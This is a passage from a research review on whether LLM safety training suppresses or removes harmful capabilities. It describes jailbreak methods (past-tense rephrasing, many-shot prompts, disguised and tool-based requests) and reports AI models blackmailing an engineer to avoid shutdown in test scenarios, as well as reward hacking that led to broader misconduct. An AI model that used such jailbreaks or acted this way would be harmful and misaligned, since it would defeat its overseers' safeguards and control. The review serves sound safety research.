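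The past-tense attack succeeded on 84% of requests with o1-mini and 78% with o1-preview, two of OpenAI's early reasoning models, though many of the answers were too general to be very useful. In successful cases, the summary of the model's reasoning included a statement that the request might be harmful, but the model often answered anyway because the question was historical. This looks more like a badly placed boundary between requests to answer and requests to refuse than a failure to recognize an unfamiliar input.

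The future tense has a weaker effect, possibly because training data contains more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events, or possibly because models treat questions about history as more benign.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion were puzzled that refusal training in English did not carry over to the past tense, since earlier research had found that it carried over to other languages. They suggest that a model represents the same sentence similarly in different languages but has to represent different tenses differently. They did not measure activations to test this. Refusals also often fail in low-resource languages, so the difference between changing the language and changing the tense is smaller than it seems. A simpler explanation is that changing the tense of a request alters its meaning, while translating it does not.

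### Adding past-tense refusals to the training data

To see whether training could close the gap, Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal. They mixed in different amounts of ordinary conversation and tested the models on the other 50 requests. They also measured how often each model refused 100 borderline but harmless requests:

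| Refusals as a share of the training data | Past-tense attack success | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

The number of refusals was the same in every mixture, so the rise in over-refusal came from having less ordinary conversation to balance them.

The fine-tuned model also refused requests that were not in its fine-tuning data, so it had learned more than to refuse specific requests. But the test used the same kind of rephrasing as the training, and the study did not check whether the model became more resistant to other disguises. The study also did not report how the model handled harmless questions about the past, so the model may have learned to refuse partly because of the phrasing. Fine-tuning would also have worked if the original model had misclassified which requests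 to refuse, so its success does not prove that past-tense requests were missing from the original training.

### Refusing in chat but acting through tools

An agent is a model that can call tools, such as a program that transfers money or retrieves a patient's records. Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, gave five open models 384 harmful requests, each in a chat version and a version with tools. For the requests each model refused in chat, they counted how often the tool version led to a forbidden call, such as one that skipped a required authorization. The rate was 10% for Command R 7B, 13% for Gemma 3 27B, 23% for Llama-3.1-70B, 29% for Mistral-7B and 52% for Qwen3-14B.

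Command R's rate is low partly because it rarely used tools. It made a tool call on only 11% of the harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. The two versions of each request also differed in wording, so the tools may not account for the whole gap.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Specifications Matter*, kept the requests identical. Llama-3.1-8B refused 58% of them in a chat format and 3% in an agent format, which added a role description, instructions for using tools and specifications of the tools. To find out which addition was responsible, they scored requests along a refusal direction taken from chat and measured how often a harmful request scored higher than a harmless one:

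| Input to Llama-3.1-8B | Harmful request scores higher |
|---|---|
| Chat | 92.7% |
| Chat padded to the length of the agent input | 91.6% |
| Agent, with tool specifications in the usual code-like format | 74.0% |
| Agent, with the same specifications as plain text | 88.5% |
| Agent, with the code-like format but nonsense words | 77.6% |

The format of the specifications therefore weakened the signal more than their content or length did. Pan and colleagues suggest that tool-use training teaches a model to associate this format with taking action. If so, the failure comes at least partly from competing objectives and not just from a gap in the safety data.

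In another test, models judged each request with the specifications in plain text before acting on it with the original specifications. The average refusal rate for harmful requests across four models rose from 23.8% to 70.6% without retraining, so the models could already tell that many of the requests they had been carrying out were harmful.

But a weak refusal signal is probably not the whole cause. Gupta and colleagues restored the signal to its level in chat, which prevented only 13% to 34% of the unsafe tool calls in four of their models. In Gemma it prevented 90%, almost entirely by stopping the model from calling a tool.

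Refusals can also carry over from text to tools. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, fine-tuned seven open models on 80 written refusals and 80 harmless examples, none of which involved a tool. They then tested whether the models would fetch a web page to help with a harmful request. The share of harmful requests for which the model fetched a page fell by 20 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B, 55 in Hermes-3 and 62 in Mistral-Nemo, and all three still fetched pages for about 95% or more of harmless requests. This transfer from text to tools is evidence against the strong thesis of Shida and colleagues, but it comes from a pilot with one training run per model. The other four models gave no clear result. Two of them, for instance, stopped using the tool even for harmless requests.

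Another explanation for unsafe agents is that safe behavior is inherently harder to generalize. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, studied a simple control problem in which a function f gives the best way to act for each task Q. They measured how sharply f can change between tasks by its Lipschitz constant, the largest possible value of

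‖f(Q₁) − f(Q₂)‖ / ‖Q₁ − Q₂‖

They proved that under certain conditions this constant is higher when the agent must also withstand disturbances. A function that changes more sharply is generally harder to learn from limited examples. In experiments that included a language model doing customer-management tasks, agents imitated safe and unsafe teachers about equally well on the training tasks, but the safe behavior generalized less well to new tasks. If the same is true of refusals, covering more tasks in training would help less than claim (b) suggests. However, safety in these experiments meant avoiding marked hazards and coping with disturbances, which is quite different from declining a harmful request.

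### From refused knowledge to unwanted conduct

Agents can also cause harm that nobody requested. In fictional scenarios designed by Anthropic, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mainly to a gap in safety training, which at the time consisted almost entirely of chat without tools. That training had been enough when people used models mostly for chat, but it was not enough for agents.

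Kutasov and colleagues suspect that where safety training covers too little, a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, including stories about badly behaved AIs. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI had a name other than Claude. Adding tool definitions to the chat training substantially reduced misconduct, even though the requests stayed the same and the tools didn't help with them.

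This extends claim (b) from what a model will disclose to how it behaves. The analogy is loose for claim (a), that the capability is intact. Blackmail requires reading email and writing a threatening message, and no developer would want to remove those abilities. Training has to suppress a tendency to misuse them. There is also no harmful request to refuse, and the model may take the scenario for fiction.

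The tendency may not come from pretraining, either. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (Anthropic, 2025) found that models that learned to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning also misbehaved in unrelated tests. Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026). Many of these models learned to cheat, but the wider misbehavior was inconsistent.

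According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the Anthropic study also found that a model's misconduct depended on the context after further RLHF. Their own experiments show how this can happen. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code, which made the models give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They then trained the models on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat. After this, the models could pass the standard tests but still gave malicious answers when a prompt contained coding cues.

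Mixing insecure code with harmless chat in the training data had a similar effect. When insecure code made up 20% of the mix, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to at most 2.1% of plain questions, but to 31.2% when the prompt asked for the answer in a code format. The harmless chat had suppressed the misaligned behavior mainly in ordinary conversation, as a local gate would. But unlike the harmful knowledge in a base model, this behavior came from deliberate fine-tuning shortly before or during the training on harmless chat.

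### Whether a repair generalizes

Kutasov and colleagues compared training that resembled the test with training that did not. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 dilemmas similar to the test scenarios, using only responses in which the model behaved well. This reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also discussed the ethical reasons, misconduct fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data. But training on such dilemmas did not reduce misconduct in a separate, broader audit.

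They then tried chats in which users ask for advice about their own ethical dilemmas. The AI faces no dilemma and uses no tools in these chats, yet 3 million tokens of them worked as well on the test scenarios as 85 million tokens of the similar dilemmas. The model trained on these chats also did best in the broader audit. The quality of the advice was crucial, since misconduct was 19% when the researchers did not have Claude revise its answers to fit Anthropic's written principles. Safety training can therefore affect behavior in situations that look very different from its examples, which a strict version of claim (b) rules out. It does not work in all of them, as Anthropic still found concerning behavior when it later explored a wider range of simulated deployments.

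For jailbreaks, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tried to teach the general rule that a disguise should make no difference. They collected requests that a model refused when asked plainly but answered in disguise, for instance inside a role-play. In the version that trains on outputs, the model learns to give the disguised request its own earlier response to the plain one, by raising

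ln p( response to the plain request | disguised request )

A second version trains on activations. It minimizes the squared distance between the model's activations on the disguised request and the original model's activations on the plain one, over the closing tokens that both prompts share. These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Measure | Original | Trained on outputs | Trained on activations |
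|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, ClearHarm requests in disguise | 67.8% | 2.9% | 52.2% |
| Attack success, jailbreaks from WildGuardTest | 47.2% | 8.4% | 24.0% |
| Harmless requests answered, XSTest | 89.5% | 77.9% | 81.4% |
| Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak | 98.1% | 73.1% | 95.2% |

The WildJailbreak requests are harmless but written in the style of a jailbreak. After training on outputs, Gemini refused more than a quarter of them, so it seems to have learned partly to react to that style. Irpan and colleagues included no examples to discourage over-refusal, and they expect that adding some would reduce these refusals.

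The attack tests mixed disguises from the training data with new ones and reported a single rate, so they cannot show how far the repair generalizes. A related experiment by Irpan and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that it generalizes well. When they used the output method to stop a small model from agreeing with users' mistaken opinions, its activations on the two versions of a question moved further apart, although its answers became more alike. If the same happens with jailbreaks, the model is learning a separate response to disguised requests instead of coming to treat them as plain ones. To find out whether the repair works on unfamiliar disguises, researchers could leave an entire family of them, such as past-tense questions, out of the training and then test the model on that family.

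## Prompts filled with hundreds of examples

Language models can learn a task from examples in the prompt. After a list of English words with their French translations, a model will usually translate the next English word into French without being asked to and without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning and call each example a shot. An attacker can use it by changing only the text before a harmful request, whereas prefilling changes the text after the request.

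The number of examples that fit in a prompt depends on the context window, the longest text a model can process at once. *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026) lists 4,096 tokens for ChatGPT at its launch in 2022, 100,000 for Claude 2 in 2023, and 1 to 2 million for Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20 in early 2026.

### From 5 examples to 256

In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (April 2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues used a helpful-only model to write hundreds of harmful questions with compliant answers. They arranged these in random order as a conversation between a user and an assistant, added a new harmful request at the end, and sent everything as a single prompt.

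The attack did not work on Claude 2.0 with 5 examples but worked consistently with 256, on tasks that ranged from insulting the user to giving instructions for building weapons. On a set of malicious requests, the share of harmful responses was still rising when the prompts reached nearly 70,000 tokens. Another test used yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy, and about 128 examples were enough to make Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B answer as a person with the trait would.

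Only the malicious requests provide much evidence about hidden capabilities, because agreeing with a callous statement takes no skill. A classifier checked whether the model refused the malicious requests, but did not check whether its answers were correct.

### A power law

Success rates are uninformative when nearly every attempt fails. Anil and colleagues therefore also measured the probability that a model gives to a particular harmful response, expressed as a negative log-probability. This is 0 for a certain response, 2.3 for one with a probability of 10%, and 6.9 for one with a probability of 0.1%. Its average over many requests followed a power law in the number of examples, n:

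−E[ ln P(harmful response | n examples) ] = C · n^(−α) + K

With one example, the value is C + K, so C sets the starting height. The formula is undefined at n = 0, but Anil and colleagues treat C as a measure of how strongly the model resists when the prompt contains no examples. The exponent α determines how fast the resistance falls as examples are added. K is the level that remains however many examples there are. It need not represent refusal, because even a model that always complied could word its answer in many ways and would give each wording a low probability.

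If K is zero, the law is a straight line on logarithmic axes, with ln C as its intercept and α as the steepness of its downward slope. The following made-up values show why the two matter so differently:

| Examples | C = 8, α = 0.5 | C = 16, α = 0.5 | C = 8, α = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.00001% | 0.03% |
| 16 | 14% | 2% | 0.03% |
| 64 | 37% | 14% | 0.03% |
| 256 | 61% | 37% | 0.03% |

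Doubling C makes the harmful response about 3,000 times less likely after one example, but an attacker can offset this by using four times as many examples. If the exponent were zero, adding examples would not make the harmful response any more likely.

The same kind of law held for six ordinary tasks, including trivia and logic questions. Anil and colleagues take this as evidence that the attack relies on the same mechanisms as in-context learning in general, which would make the attack hard to block without damaging a useful ability. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had larger exponents on many tasks, so they needed fewer examples.

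### Safety training that delays the attack

Anil and colleagues then measured how supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning changed the law. Both raised C, which made harmful responses less likely when the prompt had few examples, but neither reduced the exponent.

This ordinary training contained no many-shot prompts, so they added some. They fine-tuned a model on harmless responses to prompts with up to 10 examples, then tested it on prompts with up to 30. In a separate experiment, they replaced the usual harmful requests in reinforcement learning with many-shot prompts. C rose again in both cases, while the exponent hardly changed. *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), Anthropic's summary of the research, says that such training "merely delayed the jailbreak".

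These results count against a universal gate but only partly fit a local one. After the extra training, many-shot prompts were no longer unfamiliar, yet longer ones still became more effective with every added example. Perhaps prompts with 30 examples were still too different from the 10-example prompts used in training. Competing objectives may instead be the cause, in which case the attack provides little evidence about claim (b), that suppression holds only on the training distribution.

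A smaller experiment supports (b) more directly. Anil and colleagues swapped the user and assistant labels in the invented dialogue, translated them into another language, or replaced them with "Question" and "Answer". On the insult task, these changes shifted the intercept but not the slope, and seemed to make the attack more effective. They suggest that the altered format was further from the safety training data.

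### A Bayesian account

Why would training change the starting point and not the rate of learning? Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, offer an explanation in which the model behaves as if it were working out what kind of text it is reading. Suppose there are only two kinds, one where the assistant complies with harmful requests and one where it refuses. By Bayes' rule,

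odds of compliance after n examples = prior odds × rⁿ

The prior odds are those before any example. The ratio r is the number of times more likely a compliant example is in the first kind of text than in the second. Setting the odds to 1 gives the number of examples at which the two become equally likely:

n = ln(1 / prior odds) / ln r

| Prior odds of compliance | Each example multiplies the odds by | Examples needed for even odds |
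|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10,000 | 2 | About 13 |
| 1 to 100,000,000 | 2 | About 27 |
| 1 to 10,000 | 1.1 | About 97 |
| 1 to 10,000 | 1 | No number is enough |

If each example doubles the odds of compliance, and safety training makes compliance another 10,000 times less likely, an attacker can offset that training with only about 13 more examples. Training that reduces how much each example raises the odds is far more effective.

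The full law also includes the probability that the model gives to the correct response once it has settled on a kind of text. Arora and colleagues interpret this as the model's knowledge of the task. Under this interpretation, a lower prior is a gate that enough examples can open, while a ratio of 1 is a gate that no number of examples can open. If training had instead removed the capability, the model would become certain that the assistant complies but would still give the right answer a low probability.

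Arora and colleagues compared the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B to see which of these is affected by safety training. They used harmful requests and three personality tests, and filled as much of the context window as they could with examples. The instruct version had a lower prior for unsafe behavior, but with enough examples, the estimated probability that the text was of the unsafe kind approached its maximum in both versions. They conclude that training had made harmful behavior less likely at the start without making it harder to learn from examples. However, the instruct version generally learned better from examples than the base model, but not on the harmful requests, so the lower prior may not account for all of the suppression.

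### Weak points in the Bayesian account

The fit is weak evidence that models reason this way. Across seven instruction-tuned models, the Bayesian law had an average error of 0.163, compared with 0.160 for a logistic curve and 0.168 for a power law, and most differences were not statistically significant. Arora and colleagues say they have not proved that language models are Bayesian learners. Their law predicted better in small models trained on artificial data. When they fitted each curve to the first 5% of points and predicted the rest, the Bayesian law's error was 0.049 and the power law's was 0.062.

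Those small models are also a counterexample to the idea that training changes only the prior. Arora and colleagues trained them on sequences of symbols from five random sources, then trained them further to favor one source. Small amounts of supervised fine-tuning mostly changed the prior. Larger amounts also reduced the fitted knowledge of the other four sources, and DPO reduced the fitted knowledge of all five, including the one it was meant to favor. Every curve fitted less well as DPO continued, so the exact values are unreliable. Still, claim (a), that the capability is intact, evidently depends on the method and amount of training. Arora and colleagues suggest that real instruction tuning may spare knowledge because it uses so much less computation than pretraining.

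The worked example assumes that the hundredth example counts as much as the first. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, found that evidence builds up more slowly. With b for the logarithm of the prior odds, γ for the strength of the first example and β for the discount on later ones, their law is

ln(odds after n examples) = b + γ · n^(1−β)

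With β = 0, every example counts equally and the table above applies. If β = 0.5 and the first example still doubles the odds, an attacker needs about 177 examples to overcome prior odds of 1 to 10,000, and about 706 to overcome odds of 1 to 100 million. The lower prior requires about 530 extra examples, compared with 13 when β = 0. That could be adequate protection in a model with a short context window, but not in one that accepts a million tokens.

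Bigelow and colleagues tested the law on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with up to 128 yes-or-no questions about personality. They also added a direction for each trait to the model's activations, at different strengths. Within a moderate range of strengths, this shifted the log odds by a constant amount, as a different prior would, and the examples' effect added to that shift. For strengths left out of the fit, the predicted probabilities correlated with the measured ones at 0.98. The prior therefore seems to correspond to something inside the network that researchers can change directly, at least for simple traits that require no hidden knowledge.

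Both formulas also imply that the order of the examples shouldn't matter, but it seems to matter in practice. When Anil and colleagues put examples of refusals before a 205-example attack on Claude 2.0, the success rate fell only from 61% to 54%. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) instead adds one fixed example of safe behavior at the end of the prompt, and reports a substantial drop in attack success on both open-weight and closed models. The two studies used different models and prompts, but the contrast suggests that examples nearer the end of the prompt have more influence.

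### Fine-tuning that flattened the slope

A year after Anil and colleagues reported that training left the exponent unchanged, one of their team found otherwise. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on about 4,000 conversations. Some were many-shot attacks with between 8 and 65 examples, which ended in a refusal or a polite answer. The rest were ordinary conversations and number puzzles that the model had to solve by learning from examples. Two other models judged the responses to 100 new attacks of each type. These are the shares they considered inappropriate, with a range where the judges differed:

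| Test | Examples in prompt | Original model | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, source used in training | 48 | 44–46% | 2% |
| Harmful requests, second source | 48 | 29% | 1% |
| Harmful requests, third source | 28 | 21–22% | 4% |
| Insults | 48 | 96–97% | 0–3% |

The slope also became flatter. Adding examples no longer made the harmful response more likely on three of the four tests, but still made it slightly more likely on the fourth, which used harmful requests from the training source.

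The model could still learn from its prompt. It did as well as before at inferring a rule about ones and zeros from examples, and its score on a test of general conversation barely changed (7.73 out of 10, compared with 7.85). It also refused fewer harmless requests that sounded dangerous. Anil and colleagues had worried that protecting against the attack might damage in-context learning in general, but at this scale it evidently doesn't have to.

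Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference between the two studies to their training data. In half of their training attacks, the dialogue used invented labels for the user and the assistant instead of the model's own markers. They report that without such examples, the fine-tuned model did not generalize beyond its training set.

Prompt length may also matter. Anil and colleagues trained on up to 10 examples and tested on up to 30. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on up to 49 examples of harmful requests and tested on no more than 48. The slope was therefore flat when the test stayed within the range of the training data and persisted when the test went well beyond it. A local gate would produce this pattern, although the studies also differed in their models and methods.

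Ackerman and Panickssery used a context window of 8,192 tokens. From the remaining slope on harmful requests, they estimated that jailbreaks would start succeeding again at around 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. They describe this as four times the model's window, but other researchers have run Llama 3.1 models on prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, so this length could be tested. The result comes from a single model with 8 billion parameters.

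In Bayesian terms, the fine-tuning brought r close to 1 for harmful examples. This made the gate stronger, and nothing in the results suggests that the model lost the ability to answer. Ackerman and Panickssery did not retrain the model on harmful data, which would have been a better test of whether it kept that ability.

### Whether the examples teach or uncover

Unlike a translated or past-tense request, a many-shot prompt contains harmful answers. These answers might supply the knowledge needed to answer the final request. If so, a successful attack would not show that a capability had survived safety training.

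Anil and colleagues tested a version of this attack in which the examples and the final request came from different categories. The attack failed when the request was about deception and all the examples were about discrimination, but it worked as well as the standard attack when the examples came from every category except deception. They found the same pattern for most of the other categories they tested.

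An answer about drugs or violence doesn't explain how to run a disinformation campaign, so the model must have drawn most of what it wrote from its own weights. The narrow examples about discrimination didn't work, which suggests that not just any harmful text can overcome a refusal.

The Bayesian account can explain why variety matters. Suppose the assistant either refuses all harmful requests, complies only with discriminatory ones, or complies with everything, and the second possibility starts out 100 times as likely as the third. Examples about discrimination fit the second and third possibilities equally well, so they never change that ratio, and the probability of compliance with a request about deception can't rise above 1 in 101. A single compliant answer about drugs rules out the second possibility, and further examples then favor compliance with everything.

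The examples may still teach the model how to behave. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* treats them as a kind of temporary fine-tuning. As the number of harmful examples grows, the activations for the final request move steadily away from the region associated with refusal. But this would undermine claim (a) only if the examples taught the model the content of its answers, and not just to comply.

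When a behavior requires no special knowledge, it is harder to tell whether a prompt teaches it or uncovers it. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) examines models that start to behave badly on many subjects after reading harmful answers on one. This wider misbehavior increased when the prompt presented the answers as behavior to continue rather than as evidence to consult, so the effect depended on how the model interpreted its role as well as on the text it read. An insulting assistant may be a character that the prompt creates rather than a sign of a suppressed tendency. The insult and personality tests are therefore weak evidence about what safety training left intact.

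Even for the malicious requests, the examples may have done more than make the model willing to answer. They show how a detailed harmful answer is organized, and some of their subjects overlap with those of the requests. The experiment with different subjects is good evidence that models kept a general ability to help with common kinds of misuse. It is weaker evidence about specialist knowledge, because nobody graded the answers for accuracy.

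### Long prompts without harmful examples

Length alone may also weaken refusals. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, filled prompts of up to 128,000 tokens with harmful examples, harmless examples, one example repeated many times, ordinary prose or meaningless text. They ended each prompt with one of 50 harmful requests. On Llama models, harmless examples worked at least as well as harmful ones, and meaningless text often did too. Examples on varied subjects were not consistently more effective than examples on a single subject, contrary to what Anil and colleagues had found.

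If filler works as well as examples of compliance, the attack can't depend only on evidence about how the assistant behaves. But these comparisons all used a malicious instruction at the start of the prompt. With a safe instruction, the models mostly resisted until the prompt approached its maximum length. Examples of compliance may have had no advantage over filler because the malicious instruction had already told the model what to do. Kim and colleagues suggest that the findings on varied subjects may also conflict because they took their examples from public datasets, while Anil and colleagues generated new ones.

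The success rate first peaked at about 500 to 1,000 tokens, then fell, and rose again near the maximum length. Neither the power law nor the Bayesian formulas predict this fall.

One possible cause is that the model gives less weight to the unsafe request. *Attention Slipping* (2025) measured attention, the weight that a network gives to each earlier token when it computes the next one. The share of attention on the unsafe request dropped as jailbreaks, including many-shot ones, became more successful. *LongGuard* (2026) found a related weakness in guard models, which are classifiers used as filters. When harmless filler surrounded the unsafe content, their detection rate fell from 76% at about 250 tokens to 25% at 32,000. When the unsafe content was repeated throughout the text, the rate at 32,000 tokens was still about 68%, so dilution reduced detection more than length did. Dilution therefore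 explains the results with filler better than those of Anil and colleagues, because a many-shot prompt is full of harmful text from beginning to end.

Kim and colleagues also compared the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The instruct version resisted better than the base model after harmful examples, but worse after harmless ones, where the base model did well. Meta had trained Llama 3.1 against many-shot jailbreaks, so the improvement may be limited to prompts that resemble that training, as we would expect from a local gate. But a gate can't explain why the instruct version did worse after harmless examples. Instruction tuning probably contributed by making the model more likely to obey the malicious instruction at the start.

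## How much ability a jailbroken model keeps

A model that answers a harmful request may answer it badly, which would weaken the case for claim (a), that the capability is intact. Most studies of jailbreaks don't check whether the answers are good. Researchers call the loss of performance under a jailbreak the jailbreak tax. A large loss could mean that safety training damaged the ability or that the jailbreak makes the task harder.

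### Compliance without useful content

In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce the Scots Gaelic attack on GPT-4, which Yong and colleagues had found to work on 43% of requests, but the answers were generally vacuous or incoherent. They suspected that many published success rates also counted such answers as successes, because the judges gave credit for any response that didn't refuse.

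Their own benchmark has 313 harmful requests with checkable answers. A language model judges each response on three points, which combine into a score from 0 to 1:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two terms range from 0 to 1. A response that complies but contains nothing specific or convincing scores zero, just like a refusal. Souly and colleagues also had people score 1,361 responses. A search for refusal phrases overestimated the human scores by 0.48 on average, while the new judge was off by 0.01.

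They then tried 37 jailbreaks on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-3.1 70B. Only two averaged more than 0.5 on GPT-4o. But when they took the highest-scoring jailbreak for each request, GPT-4o averaged 0.95 and Llama averaged 0.96. The best of 37 scores will tend to be too high by chance, and the requests were fairly easy, since a person with internet access could write a good answer to any of them within an hour. Even so, these safety-trained models could evidently produce detailed answers to nearly all of them.

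A jailbroken model can score low because it is unwilling to answer well or because it is unable to. To isolate inability, Souly and colleagues ran two experiments in which refusals played little part. In one, they gave jailbroken requests to Dolphin, a version of the open model Mixtral 8×7B that its developers had trained not to refuse. In the other, they applied the jailbreaks to 171 harmless MMLU questions and gave them to GPT-4o. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that best prevented refusals in safety-trained models tended to lower answer quality the most. Since Dolphin had no refusals to overcome, the jailbreaks must have made its answers worse.

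### Models that refuse harmless questions

Judging the quality of harmful answers takes expertise, and outside researchers rarely have a version of the same model without safety training to compare it with. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers. They used 1,000 multiple-choice biology questions, 1,000 grade-school math problems and some harder competition problems.

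They first measured how many questions the original model answered correctly. Next they made it refuse the subject, applied one of eight jailbreaks and scored the questions it then answered. The tax is the share of the original accuracy that is missing:

tax = (original accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / original accuracy

Nikolić and colleagues produced the refusals in three ways. An instruction at the start of the prompt made Llama 3.1 70B refuse 99.6% of the math problems. Fine-tuning on about 9,000 examples made it refuse 95.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they relied on its existing safety training and reworded math problems to involve topics such as bombs or drug trafficking. Haiku refused 92.8% of these. Strange wording alone might lower accuracy, so they measured Haiku's original accuracy on versions of the same problems about unicorns and magic potions.

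Llama 3.1 70B originally solved 93.9% of the grade-school problems. Under the most damaging jailbreak, it correctly solved only about 8% of the problems it answered, a tax of 91%. Other jailbreaks barely reduced its accuracy, including many-shot prompts and a simple instruction that countered the one forbidding the subject. A jailbreak's success rate did not predict its tax.

Each loss in ability combines any damage from refusal training with the damage from the particular attack. The damage from refusal training is the same whichever attack one uses, so it can't be larger than the smallest loss. Nikolić and colleagues conclude from this that teaching the models to refuse had reduced their ability little or not at all.

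This reasoning is sound but limited. An instruction in the prompt doesn't change the weights, so it could not have removed any ability. Fine-tuning could have, but Nikolić and colleagues test that case mainly with an attack that retrains the model on ordinary questions and answers, which might restore lost ability as well as uncover hidden ability. Fine-tuning on a few thousand refusals is also much lighter than a developer's full safety training. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had received the full training, the jailbreak tax reached 26% even though some attacks got an answer more than 99% of the time.

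Scoring only the questions that a jailbroken model answers could also understate how much ability it loses, because those questions may be easier than average. In one test, many-shot prompts got answers to fewer than 20% of the biology questions.

### Smaller losses in stronger models

In the Llama 3.1 family, the jailbreak tax was about as high with 405 billion parameters as with 8 billion. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that among newer models, the tax clearly fell as the models became more capable. They tested 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced testers who had attacked deployed safeguards, on five Claude models and five multiple-choice science benchmarks. The questions were harmless, so the models would answer them with or without a jailbreak.

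For each combination, Zhu and colleagues tried ten prompting strategies, such as asking for the answer directly or asking for step-by-step reasoning first, and kept the highest score. They did the same without a jailbreak. These are the scores of the weakest model and of the strongest, Opus 4.6 at full thinking effort, with the jailbroken scores averaged over all 28 jailbreaks:

| Benchmark | Haiku 4.5, plain | Haiku 4.5, jailbroken | Opus 4.6, plain | Opus 4.6, jailbroken |
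|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 64.6% | 39.1% | 92.4% | 87.3% |
| WMDP Bio (biology knowledge) | 82.2% | 55.1% | 89.9% | 87.8% |
| VCT (virology) | 47.9% | 32.7% | 71.9% | 67.4% |
| ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 53.7% | 37.5% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| CloningScenarios (DNA cloning) | 57.6% | 39.7% | 97.0% | 73.2% |

On average, Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its plain score and Opus 4.6 lost 7.7%. The other models' losses ranged from about 24% for Sonnet 4 to 11% for Opus 4.6 without extended thinking.

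Most of the loss at full thinking effort comes from CloningScenarios. Without that benchmark, the average loss would be 3.5%. The plain scores on it are all multiples of 1/33, so it probably has 33 questions, and a score of 97.0% would mean 32 correct answers. The same model scored 63.6% when asked for the answer directly, so the measured ability depends heavily on the prompting strategy.

The best score from ten strategies fairly represents a persistent attacker who tunes the prompt, but an attacker who uses a single strategy would usually get a score several points lower from a jailbroken model. Measuring the loss as a share of the whole score also understates it, because guessing among GPQA's four options gives about 25%. Haiku 4.5 lost 39% of its GPQA score, but about 64% of the part above guessing. For Opus 4.6 at full effort, subtracting the guessing score raises the loss only from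 5.5% to 7.6%.

Nikolić and colleagues may have seen no benefit from model size because of the jailbreaks they chose. Their most damaging attacks had another language model rewrite the text around the question, which could confuse a strong model as much as a weak one. None of the jailbreaks in the Claude study worked that way, and 19 of the 28 disguised the question in some kind of code, which stronger models are better at reading.

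### Decoding, reasoning and long tasks

A model that can't decode a disguised question will get it wrong however much it knows about the subject. Zhu and colleagues examined transcripts from three models on GPQA and found that success at decoding correlated strongly with accuracy (r = 0.79). Opus 4.5 could decode several disguises that Haiku 4.5 could not. Haiku could answer many of the same questions when they were written plainly, so much of its loss came from the attack and not from safety training. Jailbreaks that didn't use a code mostly caused single-digit losses in Sonnet 4 and more capable models.

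Stronger models lost more on questions that required reasoning. Zhu and colleagues estimated how much reasoning each benchmark needs by comparing the best strategy that includes reasoning with answering directly. The difference was 25 percentage points for GPQA, where the average loss across all models was 21.8%, and 1 point for WMDP Bio, where the average loss was 12.0%. They call the pattern suggestive because they had only five benchmarks, which also differ in other ways. Handling a complicated prompt may use up some of the capacity the model needs for reasoning, but they did not test this.

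However, a jailbreak can be powerful without greatly reducing the model's ability. The one that was best at evading Anthropic's filters lowered Opus 4.6's score by only 2% at full thinking effort. Jailbreaks that added more tokens generally lowered scores more (rank correlation 0.69).

The losses were much larger in a preliminary test with agents. Opus 4.6 attempted 30 open-ended biology tasks under each of nine jailbreaks, using tools and delegating work to other agents. It scored 58.6% without a jailbreak, and the jailbreaks reduced that score by an average of 40% in relative terms, with losses ranging from 1.7% to 75.6%. Jailbreaks written for single questions may be poorly suited to long tasks, so one designed for agents might reduce the score less.

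Zhu and colleagues used a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 for this test, so the jailbreaks account for the entire 40% overhead. The figure helps estimate what an attacker could achieve, but it doesn't measure how safety training affects an ability.

### What the baseline leaves out

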